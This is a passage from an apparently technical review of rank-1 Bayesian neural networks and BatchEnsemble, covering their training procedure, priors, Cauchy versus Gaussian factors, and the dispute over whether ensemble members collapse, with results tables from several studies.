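Training a rank-1 BNN means learning the shared matrices W and the mean and standard deviation of every factor. Dusenberry and colleagues learn all of these jointly, starting from random values. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) groups rank-1 noise with methods that need a pretrained network, but the original procedure doesn't need one.

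### The procedure

With K components, training runs as follows.

1. Initialise W and the biases as in an ordinary network.
2. For each component, set the means of r and s to random signs (+1 or −1) or to Gaussian draws around 1.
3. Set all the standard deviations close to zero.
4. Take a batch of B training examples and copy it K times, one copy per component.
5. For each example in a component's copy, draw r and s once from that component and run the example through the perturbed network.
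6. Compute the loss.
7. Update W, the biases, the means and the standard deviations by backpropagation.
8. Return to step 4, raising the weight of the KL term linearly until it reaches 1 after about two thirds of training.

Every layer has factors except the normalisation layers, which standardise the mean and variance of a layer's outputs. The identity for separate draws in the previous section lets each layer process all K × B copies with one matrix product.

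Step 2 makes the components different from each other. With random sign vectors of length 512, the components start out nearly orthogonal, since the cosine between two such vectors is typically within 0.05 of zero. Gaussian draws around 1 separate them less. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the cosine is about 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. A single number in the published settings selects between the two options. For the image classifiers this number is negative, so it cannot be a probability of flipping a sign, and these networks evidently started from Gaussian draws.

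### The loss

The loss for one batch is

L = −(N/B) Σ_b (1/K) Σₖ log p(y_b | x_b, W, r_bk, s_bk) + β [KL(q(r) ‖ p(r)) + KL(q(s) ‖ p(s))] − log p(W)

r_bk and s_bk are the factors drawn for example b from component k, and β is the weight raised from 0 to 1 in step 8. Only the first and last terms contain W, so training fits W by penalised maximum likelihood. It fits q(r) and q(s) by variational inference, using the first two terms.

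If the prior on W is Gaussian with standard deviation τ, then −log p(W) equals ‖W‖²/(2τ²) plus a constant, where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Programs usually add a penalty λ‖W‖² to the average loss per example, which is equivalent to this prior when τ = 1/√(2Nλ). For CIFAR-10, with N = 50,000 training examples and the published λ of 0.0001, τ is 0.32.

For a single Gaussian factor with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a prior with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the divergence is

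KL = log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − 1/2

The published CIFAR-10 prior has μ₀ = 1 and σ₀ = 0.1. For a factor with σ = 0.032, the divergence from this prior is 0.70 if μ = 1 and 13.2 if μ = 1.5, so moving the mean increases the divergence far more than narrowing the spread does. The divergence of a mixture has no closed form, but it is never larger than the average of its components' divergences.

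A prior mean of 1 also fixes the scale of W. Doubling r and halving W leaves the network unchanged, so without a prior on r, training could keep reducing the penalty on W by shrinking W and enlarging r to compensate.

### What the prior on the factors implies for the weights

Suppose each entry of W has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ. For fixed r and s, the perturbed weight w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼrᵢsⱼ is also Gaussian, with standard deviation τ|rᵢsⱼ|. A prior on r and s is therefore a prior on the scales of the perturbed weights. This makes the prior hierarchical, meaning that one distribution sets the parameters of another.

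Averaging over the unknown scales gives each weight heavier tails than a Gaussian has. Kurtosis, a measure of tail weight, is 3 for any Gaussian. For Gaussian factors with mean 1 and standard deviation σ₀, the kurtosis of a perturbed weight is

3 [(1 + 6σ₀² + 3σ₀⁴)/(1 + σ₀²)²]²

The kurtosis of a single weight is 18.75 at σ₀ = 1 but only 3.24 at σ₀ = 0.1. Dusenberry and colleagues tried prior spreads of 0.05, 0.1 and 1, and used 0.05 or 0.1 in their published Gaussian models. At those two values, the prior barely changes the tails of a single weight's distribution, and its main effect is to make weights in the same row or column vary together.

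They compared priors on r alone, on s alone and on both, and put distributions on both vectors in their final models. In the previous section's example, with 512 equal contributions and σ = 0.1, noise on r alone varies the output by 10% of its mean, while noise on s alone varies it by 0.44%. But noise on r has no effect when the output is zero, so using both avoids either extreme.

Scales are normally positive, which suggests a prior on positive numbers only. Dusenberry and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by comparing Gaussian factors with log-Gaussian ones, which are always positive, over three runs of each. Test accuracy was comparable, but the Gaussian factors had better NLL and ECE. On corrupted images, the two had equal NLL. The proposed explanation is that a negative factor can reverse the sign of a layer's input or output. Gaussian factors are negative mainly when their means are.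 A factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 would have to fall ten standard deviations below its mean to become negative, whereas initial means drawn around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 are negative 2.3% of the time. For CIFAR-100, the published standard deviation of the initial means is 1, which makes 16% of them negative.

### Gaussian or Cauchy factors

The Cauchy distribution has a centre and a scale, like the Gaussian, but its tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance. The covariance formulas of the previous section therefore don't apply to Cauchy factors. A Cauchy variable falls more than ten times its scale from its centre 6.3% of the time, while the chance of a Gaussian variable falling more than ten standard deviations from its mean is about 10⁻²³.

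A Cauchy prior also puts less pressure on the centres of the factors. The divergence between two Cauchy distributions with scales γ and γ₀, whose centres are a distance d apart, is

KL = log[((γ + γ₀)² + d²)/(4γγ₀)]

With γ₀ = 0.1 and γ = 0.001, moving the centre from 1 to 1.5 adds 3.2 to the divergence in the Cauchy case, compared with 12.5 in the Gaussian example. Moving it from 1 to 2 adds 4.6, compared with 50. Components can therefore stay far apart with little added divergence. Dusenberry and colleagues give a related explanation, that Cauchy factors work well because heavy tails cover more of a region of good weights, while several light-tailed components might settle on almost the same solution.

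Their results depend on the network. In the table, CIFAR-10-C is the CIFAR-10 test set with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. MIMIC-III is a set of hospital records from which a recurrent network predicts whether a patient will die.

| Data set | NLL, Gaussian | NLL, Cauchy | Samples per component (Gaussian, Cauchy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 4, 4 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.80 | 0.74 | 4, 4 |
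| CIFAR-100 | 0.692 | 0.689 | 1, 4 |
| ImageNet | 0.886 | 0.897 | 1, 4 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.209 | 0.211 | 25, 25 |

The advantage is clearest on CIFAR-10-C, where accuracy rises from 77.3% to 80.5%, although calibration worsens, with ECE rising from 0.074 to 0.090. On CIFAR-100, the gap in NLL is small enough that the extra samples might explain it, but accuracy is also higher, at 82.4% against 81.3%. On ImageNet, the Cauchy network performs worse even with four times as many samples.

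Dusenberry and colleagues suspect that extreme draws make training unstable in deeper networks and recurrent ones. ResNet-50, the ImageNet network, has more layers than the one for CIFAR, and a recurrent network applies the same layers at every step of a sequence, hundreds of times for some patients. A simple calculation supports their suspicion. The published Cauchy posteriors start with a scale of only 0.001, but each draw of the 1,024 factors in a 512 × 512 layer still contains on average 0.65 factors more than 1 away from their centre. Any such factor at least doubles a signal, cancels it or reverses it, and later layers pass the error on.

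The MIMIC-III result is weak evidence about Cauchy priors. Under the published settings, the KL weight rises over 694,216 steps, but training ends after 12,000, so the weight would never exceed 1.7%. If these numbers are correct, the prior had almost no influence on that network.

Dusenberry and colleagues propose, as future work, combining a heavy-tailed prior with a light-tailed posterior. This is mathematically sound because the divergence from a Gaussian posterior to a Cauchy prior is finite. The reverse is impossible because the divergence from a Cauchy posterior to a Gaussian prior depends on the posterior's variance, which makes it infinite.

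### How many components

A mixture of K components can describe several solutions, not just variation around one. The mixture is global, meaning that a prediction uses the same component in every layer. If each layer chose its component independently, a 28-layer network with four components per layer would have 4²⁸ combinations, and training would sample almost none of them.

On CIFAR-10, Dusenberry and colleagues varied K from 1 to 16. Results improved up to eight components and got worse at 16. They attribute the decline to the way they train. To keep memory use constant, they hold the total batch size K × B fixed, so more components leave room for fewer distinct examples. With a total of 512, the arithmetic is:

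| Components K | Distinct examples B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 512 |
| 4 | 128 |
| 8 | 64 |
| 16 | 32 |

With 16 components, W still receives gradients from 512 forward passes, but on only 32 images. Passes on the same image tend to give similar gradients, so their average is noisier than it would be with 512 different images. We therefore can't conclude from the decline that 16 components are too many for the posterior. A fairer test would hold B fixed, which takes more memory, or run a random subset of the components on each batch.

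The published models use four components. Seligmann and colleagues, who included rank-1 networks in a large comparison of Bayesian methods, mostly use five to match their ensembles of five. Extra components seem worthwhile mainly when training starts from scratch. When Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned transformers to classify text, neither multiple components nor ordinary ensembles helped. They suspect that members that start from the same pretrained weights all end up at nearly the same solution. When they trained networks from scratch to estimate wealth from satellite images, the rank-1 network was the best calibrated of all their models.

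### Average or mixture likelihood

There are two ways to score K components on an example. The mixture likelihood averages their probabilities and then takes the logarithm, which matches how the network makes predictions. The average log-likelihood takes the logarithm for each component first. Jensen's inequality, which holds because the logarithm curves downwards, orders the two:

log[(1/K) Σₖ pₖ] ≥ (1/K) Σₖ log pₖ

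pₖ is the probability that component k assigns to the correct answer. If two components assign 0.9 and 0.1, the mixture loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693 and the average loss is (0.105 + 2.303)/2 = 1.204. The variational loss is an upper bound on −log p(D), so using the average loosens the bound. The mixture likelihood therefore looks like the better choice on theoretical grounds.

Dusenberry and colleagues compared training on the mixture likelihood with training on the average of the components' log-likelihoods on CIFAR-10. Both losses led to the same performance on the training set, but networks trained with the average had better NLL, accuracy and ECE on the test set, even though all evaluation used the mixture likelihood. Their individual components were also better.

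They conjecture that the average loss is easier to optimise and lets the network explore more distinct solutions. A possible reason is that, under the mixture loss, component k receives a share pₖ/Σⱼpⱼ of the gradient from each example. In the example above, the component that is already right receives 90% and the wrong one receives 10%. A component can therefore remain wrong on examples that another component predicts well, and this specialisation may not carry over to new images. Under the average loss, both receive 50%, so each component has to learn the whole task, as each network in a deep ensemble does.

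A tighter bound would be more attractive if the model were correct, meaning that some setting of its weights and factors generated the data. Dusenberry and colleagues limit their conclusion to misspecified models, which they say include overparameterised networks. Their comparison covers one architecture on one data set.

### Initial spread and KL annealing

They also compared starting values for the standard deviations, which they express as dropout rates. Dropout with rate p also multiplies the units it keeps by 1/(1 − p), which gives each unit a random multiplier with mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p). The corresponding Gaussian factor has

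σ = √(p/(1 − p))

Common dropout rates of 0.1 to 0.3 correspond to standard deviations of 0.33 to 0.65. In a hyperparameter search with 96 runs per starting value, larger initial standard deviations gave much lower accuracy and slightly better calibration, with little change in NLL. Dusenberry and colleagues recommend starting with a standard deviation near zero. Their Gaussian models use a dropout rate of 0.001, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.032.

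KL annealing, the gradual increase of β in step 8, also makes early training resemble that of an ordinary network. At full weight, the KL term would pull the deliberately scattered initial means strongly toward the prior mean, which would tend to bring the components together before they had learned different solutions. With a scatter of 0.5 and a prior spread of 0.1, each factor starts with an average penalty of 12.5 for its mean alone.

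The published settings for the two image data sets are as follows.

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Wide ResNet-28-10 | ResNet-50 |
| Prior spread, Gaussian | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Prior scale, Cauchy | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Epochs | 250 | 135 |
| Epochs of KL annealing | 200 | 90 |
| L2 penalty λ | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The text of the paper gives the annealing period as two thirds of training, which is right for ImageNet, but the period for CIFAR-10 is 80%. The difference probably matters little, since Dusenberry and colleagues also tried a third and a quarter and found that the choice had little effect on the results. The ordinary networks needed fewer epochs, 200 on CIFAR-10 and 90 on ImageNet. A rank-1 network also processes each example four times per epoch, so training it takes about five times as much computation as training an ordinary one on CIFAR-10 and six times as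 much on ImageNet. Seligmann and colleagues measured about four times the training time in their implementation.

Annealing ends at β = 1, which restores the proper variational loss. Some other methods keep β below 1 permanently. This is equivalent to counting every training example 1/β times, as dividing the loss by β shows. With β = 0.2, 50,000 images count as 250,000, which makes the posterior too narrow. Toure and Stephens include such a scale in their loss. Seligmann and colleagues tried 0.2, 0.5 and 1 for mean-field networks on small tabular data sets, and the networks generally predicted better with the lower values. Dusenberry and colleagues avoid a fixed scale because it complicates the Bayesian interpretation.

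### How training goes wrong

Too much noise early in training keeps the network from learning, so it underfits and has poor accuracy on the training data as well as the test data. Dusenberry and colleagues searched extensively for good settings, but their mean-field baseline reached only 94.7% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.0% for an ordinary network.

A better optimiser can avoid much of this problem without reducing the number of random weights. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) trains a mean-field posterior with IVON, which uses the curvature of the loss to set each weight's step size and spread. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, IVON reached 77.5% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for standard stochastic gradient descent. It needed about as much computation as the popular optimiser Adam. Much of the early disappointment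 with fully random networks may therefore have come from how people trained them.

IVON also depends on the initial spread. Ignoring the weight penalty, a starting curvature of h₀ gives an initial standard deviation of about 1/√(Nh₀). For N = 50,000, raising h₀ across its usual range from 0.01 to 1 reduces this standard deviation from 0.045 to 0.0045. Shen and colleagues report that a very small h₀, and so a wide spread, can destabilise training, while a large h₀ can give poor performance.

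**Spreads that never grow.** Starting near zero carries the opposite risk. The likelihood favours small spreads, and the KL term has to widen them. Suppose the training loss, summed over all N examples, has curvature h in the direction of one factor. Balancing the two forces gives

σ² = 1/(h/β + 1/σ₀²)

For σ₀ = 0.1 and h = 300, the best standard deviation is 0.018 when β = 0.1 and 0.05 when β = 1. A factor whose standard deviation starts at 0.032 should therefore narrow first and widen later, but by then the training steps are small. In the CIFAR-10 settings, β reaches 1 at epoch 200, when the learning rate has fallen to 0.8% of its initial value. On ImageNet, β reaches 1 as the learning rate falls to 1% of its initial value.

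If the standard deviations stay too small, accuracy looks normal but repeated draws from one component give almost identical predictions. The model then behaves like K point estimates, and more samples per component don't help. Dusenberry and colleagues raise a similar concern, that a nearly deterministic start may lead to poorly estimated uncertainty, but they judge the gain in accuracy to be worth it. Comparing the learned standard deviations with their starting values and with the prior is a quick check.

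Training with Cauchy factors can be unstable because extreme draws produce extreme gradients, which would probably cause sudden jumps in the training loss. Clipping the gradient norm reduces the damage. In the MIMIC-III settings, the limit is 7.3 for Gaussian factors and 1.8 for Cauchy factors. The initial scale of 0.001 is another precaution.

Training with too few distinct examples shows up as worse results when components are added at a fixed total batch size, as happened at K = 16.

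Some failures have no clear explanation. Seligmann and colleagues found that both rank-1 and ordinary mean-field networks failed catastrophically on a small tabular data set about the energy efficiency of buildings. An earlier version of IVON, which also fits a mean-field posterior, did not fail. This suggests that optimisation caused the failure, at least for the mean-field network. But that version of IVON did significantly worse than the other methods on the satellite images, so it isn't a general remedy.

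### Code and later practice

Dusenberry and colleagues released their experiments as part of Edward2, a library for probabilistic models. Google Research's *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* describes a successor, Uncertainty Baselines, which contains 83 tuned baselines across 19 methods, including rank-1 networks. According to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the number of processor cores often determines the total batch size, so changing the number of cores can matter a great deal. The published CIFAR-10 settings assume eight cores with a batch of 64 each. Using the same settings on one core would cut the total from 512 to 64, and with four components that might leave only 16 distinct images per step.

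Batch normalisation needs some care when the weights are random. It keeps running averages of each unit's mean and variance during training and uses them for prediction, but these statistics change with every draw of the weights. One remedy is to recompute them for each sampled network. Seligmann and colleagues avoid running averages and keep the learned parameters of their normalisation layers as point estimates.

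Training a recurrent network requires deciding how often to sample the weights. Toure and Stephens, who build each weight matrix from two thin random matrices, sample once per batch and reuse the sample at every time step. The loss then correctly counts the KL term once per sequence, because the whole sequence passes through a single sampled network.

People who already have a trained network can avoid most of this procedure. *Make Me a BNN* (Franchi, 2024) adds a small random module to the normalisation layers of a trained network and fine-tunes it for a few epochs, partly to avoid unstable training. This takes less compute than joint training, but W has already converged before the noise is added, whereas joint training optimises W under many different rescalings from the start.

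## BatchEnsemble: the same vectors without the noise

Rank-1 BNNs grew out of an ensemble method that has no noise. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, took the identity that Wen had already used in Flipout and gave each of K ensemble members its own pair of learned vectors over one shared matrix per layer:

Wₖ = W ∘ rₖsₖᵀ

Gradient descent trains W and all K pairs together. The result is exactly K networks, and the average of their probabilities is the prediction.

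### Splitting a batch or repeating it

To predict, a program copies the batch K times, gives each copy one member's vectors and runs all the copies in one pass. During training, Wen and colleagues instead split each batch among the members, so with 128 images and four members, each member trains on 32. A training step then takes hardly more computation than an ordinary one, but each member gets only a quarter of the images in an epoch. They compensated by training for 375 epochs instead of 250. They also note that batch normalisation needs at least 32 examples to work well on CIFAR, which limits how finely a batch can be split.

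The alternative is to repeat every image for every member, as rank-1 BNNs do. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, this way in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026). One network took 15 minutes, BatchEnsemble with four members took 61, and a deep ensemble of four took 75. Repeating images therefore keeps the memory saving but loses most of the saving in training time.

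The two sets of CIFAR-10 runs, each with four members and batches of 128 images, compare as follows.

| | Split batches (2020) | Repeated batches (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Images per member in each step | 32 | 128 |
| Epochs | 375 | 75 |
| Times each member trains on an image | about 94 | 75 |
| Updates of W | about 147,000 | about 29,000 |

### The results of 2020

Wen and colleagues reported that, with four members each, BatchEnsemble needed a third of the time and memory of a deep ensemble at test time. A prediction still takes four forward passes, so the amount of computation does not fall. The time saving depends on having hardware that a single pass would leave partly idle.

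They tested image classification with ResNet-32, widened to four times its usual number of filters.

| | One network | Monte Carlo dropout | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 95.31% | 95.72% | 95.94% | 96.30% |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy | 78.32% | 78.89% | 80.32% | 81.02% |
| CIFAR-10 ECE | 0.0327 | 0.0289 | 0.0237 | 0.0232 |
| CIFAR-100 ECE | 0.0928 | 0.0899 | 0.0889 | 0.0682 |

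BatchEnsemble achieved 64% of the deep ensemble's gain in accuracy over a single network on CIFAR-10 and 74% on CIFAR-100. For calibration, it achieved 95% of the gain on CIFAR-10 but only 16% on CIFAR-100. Some of its improvement over a single network may come from the 125 extra epochs of training. An ensemble of four shallower networks using the same memory was less accurate than BatchEnsemble on both data sets, reaching 95.59% on CIFAR-10 and 79.09% on CIFAR-100.

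In English–German translation, BatchEnsemble lowered perplexity (the exponential of the NLL per word piece) from 4.30 to 4.26 but did not improve BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality. Wen and colleagues also used the vectors to learn tasks one after another. They trained W and one pair of vectors on the first task, froze W, and then trained only a new pair and a new final layer for each later task. Learning a hundred tasks drawn from ImageNet this way increased the parameter count by 20%. The vectors can therefore adapt one fixed matrix to fairly different tasks when the training data require it.

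### A mixture of points and a mixture of distributions

Dusenberry and colleagues describe BatchEnsemble as a mixture of Dirac deltas, distributions that put all their probability on one point:

q(r, s) = (1/K) Σₖ δ(r − rₖ) δ(s − sₖ)

A rank-1 BNN with Gaussian factors replaces each point with a distribution centred on it:

q(r, s) = (1/K) Σₖ N(r; rₖ, diag(σₖ²)) N(s; sₖ, diag(ρₖ²))

Here σₖ and ρₖ contain the standard deviations of the entries of r and s. As they shrink to zero, the second formula becomes the first.

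Removing the noise also changes the loss. The KL divergence between a Gaussian factor and its Gaussian prior contains the term log(σ₀/σ), which grows without limit as σ shrinks, so the divergence is infinite for a single point. BatchEnsemble leaves out the KL term and trains on the average of the members' log-likelihoods, with an L2 penalty on W. This is penalised maximum likelihood for K networks at once, and nothing in the loss keeps the members apart or ties them to a prior. Blørstad and colleagues still call the method a practical Bayesian approximation, because the average over the members takes the place of the posterior predictive.

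### What the spread adds

A trained BatchEnsemble with four members contains only four models and would need more training to add a fifth, whereas a rank-1 BNN with four components can generate any number of new models by sampling.

The rank-1 BNN's members also disagree with each other more than BatchEnsemble's do, at the same or better accuracy. Dusenberry and colleagues measured this at a series of checkpoints near the end of training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They computed the fraction of test images on which two members choose different classes, averaged it over all pairs, and divided by the error rate, since less accurate members disagree more anyway. They suggest that several points can settle in one valley of the loss and become nearly the same function, while a component with spread can cover a wide valley by itself.

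That explanation is plausible, but the measurement doesn't isolate it. Even two draws from the same component disagree because of the noise, so the higher figure doesn't show that the centres of the four components are further apart. Separate evidence suggests that some noise around each point helps. When Wen and colleagues combined BatchEnsemble with Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy and calibration on corrupted images improved to a level competitive with a deep ensemble.

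### The dispute over collapse

In January 2026, two studies reached opposite conclusions about how much BatchEnsemble's members differ. Zamyatin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with four members and five random seeds. They tested it on ordinary images, on the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers that fit none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. They measured how much the members differed using the entropy-based epistemic uncertainty defined earlier.

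| | One network | Monte Carlo dropout | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL, CIFAR-10 | 0.237 | 0.210 | 0.230 | 0.152 |
| NLL, CIFAR-10-C | 2.545 | 2.054 | 2.357 | 1.682 |
| AUROC, SVHN | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.888 | 0.924 |
| Divergence, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| Divergence, CIFAR-10-C | – | 0.088 | 0.008 | 0.176 |
| Divergence, SVHN | – | 0.122 | 0.010 | 0.277 |

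AUROC is the probability that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. By this measure, BatchEnsemble detected the SVHN house numbers no better than a single network. The divergence between its members was about 5% of the deep ensemble's on familiar images and under 4% on SVHN, where disagreement would have been most useful.

To compare BatchEnsemble's members, Zamyatin and colleagues trained a small fully connected network, with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The four members chose the same class on almost every input, including corrupted digits and pictures of clothing. Their weights were also nearly identical, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The members of a deep ensemble differed clearly in both their predictions and their weights.

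They also argue that the combinations of K weight matrices BatchEnsemble can reach have measure zero among all combinations, because for an m × n layer they depend on mn + K(m + n) numbers, while those of a deep ensemble depend on Kmn. This is true, but it cannot explain why the members are nearly identical, since members with random sign vectors belong to the same measure-zero set and their weights are almost orthogonal to each other.

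Blørstad and colleagues studied tabular data and time series instead of images, using ten members and fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. BatchEnsemble matched or nearly matched the deep ensemble on most measures. On Adult, which involves predicting income from census records, it had the best accuracy and NLL of all the methods. The results for epistemic uncertainty are less consistent. Each cell below gives the value on familiar data, then under shift, as a variance for the two regression sets (California and Diabetes) and an entropy difference for the others.

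| Data set | BatchEnsemble | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.001, 0.073 | 0.013, 0.176 | 0.001, 0.386 |
| Diabetes | 0.001, 0.001 | 0.027, 0.029 | 0.000, 0.001 |
| Adult | 0.007, 0.009 | 0.022, 0.022 | 0.027, 0.031 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.016, 0.015 | 0.004, 0.007 | 0.007, 0.009 |
| Phoneme | 0.009, 0.026 | 0.022, 0.034 | 0.007, 0.017 |

BatchEnsemble's members clearly did not collapse on California, where their epistemic variance rose by a factor of 73, though it reached only a fifth of the deep ensemble's. The deep ensemble's larger variance seems excessive given the errors. Both methods had a root-mean-square error of about 0.18 on the shifted data, which is a mean squared error of 0.032. With the aleatoric part included, BatchEnsemble predicted an average variance of 0.111 and the deep ensemble 0.417, so both overstated their errors, the deep ensemble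 by far more. The deep ensemble still had a slightly better NLL, which also depends on which inputs receive the large variances.

For time series, Blørstad and colleagues built GRUBE, a BatchEnsemble version of the gated recurrent unit, which is a recurrent layer with learned gates that control how much of its memory it keeps at each step. GRUBE gives every member its own vectors for both gates and for the proposed new memory. It had the lowest error and NLL of the four methods when forecasting American electricity production and Melbourne temperatures five steps ahead, and it used 10,790 parameters, compared with 55,380 for the deep ensemble. The deep ensemble was better calibrated on the temperatures. No version of GRUBE that lacked member vectors for some of the gates or the proposed memory did consistently as well as the full one.

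Members do not always become identical in image classifiers either. *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification* (2020) measured how much members disagree under several methods. BatchEnsemble's members disagreed more than those of a variant with varied hyperparameters, which usually disagreed at least as much as those of deep ensembles. *FiLM-Ensemble* (2022) tested a related method that also shares most weights but scales and shifts the features separately for each member, and found its members more diverse than a deep ensemble's. These results are evidence against the idea that sharing weights must make members identical, but they don't establish good uncertainty, because high disagreement can come from extra mistakes as well as from useful variety.

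### What could explain the difference

Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of their disagreement with the 2020 results to scale. They suggest that much of the gain reported in 2020 came from the extra capacity of the earlier networks, which were wider and deeper and trained for longer. Capacity alone cannot explain BatchEnsemble's lead over a single network of the same size, though it may affect how different the members can become.

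We can compare network sizes by the share of a deep ensemble's improvement in NLL that BatchEnsemble obtains. The ResNet-18 figures below come from Zamyatin et al. and the rest from Dusenberry et al.

| Network and data | One network | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.875 | 0.734 | 0.666 | 67% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.159 | 0.143 | 0.114 | 36% |
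| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.237 | 0.230 | 0.152 | 8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.943 | 0.951 | 0.877 | None |

Size by itself doesn't fit, because ResNet-50 has more than twice as many weights as ResNet-18 and gained nothing. Size relative to the amount of data fits better. ImageNet has over a million training images against CIFAR's 50,000, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class where CIFAR-10 has 5,000. Wen and colleagues had proposed this explanation in 2020. With few data, they argue, the weights stay near their initial values, so members that start apart remain apart. They trained ResNet-32 on parts of CIFAR-10 and measured these accuracies:

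| Training data used | One network | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.22% | 95.61% | 96.09% |
| 50% | 92.20% | 92.93% | 93.01% |
| 20% | 82.32% | 86.08% | 86.17% |
| 10% | 69.37% | 76.75% | 76.77% |

With all the data, BatchEnsemble achieved less than half of the ensemble's gain. With half the data or less, it achieved at least 90% of that gain, and its members disagreed with each other about as much as separately trained networks did.

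The tabular results don't follow this pattern. The California network has about 1,400 weights and biases for some 16,000 training examples, far fewer per example than ResNet-18, yet its members differed. Another possible factor is how many parameters each member has of its own, relative to the shared network. On California, ten members raise the parameter count from 1,410 to 3,704, so each member adds roughly a sixth of the shared network's count. The proportion is about 2% in the MNIST network and about 0.1% in ResNet-18. But it is even smaller in Wide ResNet-28-10, where BatchEnsemble did help.

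The effect of training length is harder to assess. Each member trained on each image about 94 times in the 2020 runs and 75 times in the 2026 runs, not a large difference, but W received five times as many updates in 2020. It is also unclear whether longer training helps or hurts. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, accepts the finding of collapse and attributes it to the shared gradient overwhelming the small rank-1 perturbations. If so, longer training should bring the members closer together and make the 2020 runs worse. But the survey reports no experiment on this, and the perturbations are not small at the start. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the factors from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, which gives each weight a standard deviation of 75% of its size.

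Initialisation has received too little scrutiny. Wen and colleagues recommend random signs for the vectors, and Blørstad and colleagues used them. The cosine similarity between two members' weights is roughly the similarity of their r vectors times that of their s vectors, so it starts near 0 with random signs and near 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with the Gaussian draws. Signs also matter more than sizes in a ReLU network. Without a bias, a positive output factor only changes how strongly a unit responds, while a negative one makes it respond to the opposite half of its inputs, and few of the Gaussian factors start out negative.

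Even so, 0.64 is well below the similarity of nearly 1 that Zamyatin and colleagues found on MNIST. Either training pulled the members together or they started closer than the description implies. Similarities recorded during training would show which, but the published ones were measured after training.

Blørstad and colleagues instead suspect convolutions, because a convolutional layer reuses each weight across the image, which limits how much the members can differ. They admit that this cannot explain the MNIST result, since the network there had no convolutions. Zamyatin and colleagues tried to make the members differ more by perturbing individual 3 × 3 filters instead of whole channels. Divergence on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.002 to 0.010 and AUROC on SVHN from 0.888 to 0.911, but accuracy fell from 93.8% to 93.1%. The change also removes most of the storage saving, because each member then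 stores six numbers for every nine shared weights.

The collapse in ResNet-18 seems real under the conditions tested, and the tabular results show that it isn't inherent in the method. The cause is still unknown because the studies differ in several ways. Training the same ResNet-18 with random signs would be a first test that needs little compute.

### Controlling diversity with TabM and LoMETab

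Work on tabular data gives more direct evidence about initialisation. In *TabM*, Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko (2024) applied BatchEnsemble to fully connected networks with 32 members and tested variants on 46 data sets. Ordinary BatchEnsemble did better than 32 networks trained side by side without shared weights. They conclude that sharing weights regularises the model, limiting overfitting.

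The vector that scales the first layer's inputs mattered most. Removing it made the results worse, while removing every other member-specific vector and bias made them slightly better than full BatchEnsemble's. The final design, TabM, restores all the vectors. The factors that scale the first layer's inputs start at random values, and all the others start at 1. The members therefore begin by scaling the input differently and can diverge further during training. The importance of the first vector may explain why, in an ablation by Blørstad and colleagues, a ten-layer network did significantly worse with member vectors in fewer than eight layers. They always kept the vectors in the last layers, so every reduced version lacked those in the first layer.

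TabM's 32 members were individually weak and overfitted, and even the best was no better than an ordinary network, yet their average generalised well. Identical members could not produce this gap between individual and average performance. The design also seems to use the shared weights more fully. On average, 29% of an ordinary network's units responded to none of 2,048 training examples, compared with 14% for a simplified TabM.

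The main setting for TabM's ensemble is the number of members. Gorishniy and colleagues found that wider and deeper networks could use more members, but that too many reduced performance, perhaps because one set of weights can hold only a limited number. After training, they could greedily discard members until an average of 8.8 out of 32 remained, and these performed almost as well as the full set. Gorishniy and colleagues did not test uncertainty estimates.

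Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LoMETab*, add two further controls. They give member k the weights

Wₖ = W ∘ (1 + AₖBₖᵀ)

where 1 is a matrix of ones and Aₖ and Bₖ each have ρ columns, so that their product has rank at most ρ. All entries of Aₖ and Bₖ start as Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ_init. With ρ = 2 or more, this family contains every BatchEnsemble mask, because rsᵀ − 1 is the difference of two rank-1 matrices and so has rank at most 2. It also contains masks that BatchEnsemble cannot produce. If one member uses W unchanged and another multiplies a 2 × 2 block of it by rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the ratio of their weights has determinant 3 and hence rank 2, whereas the ratio between two BatchEnsemble members always has rank 1.

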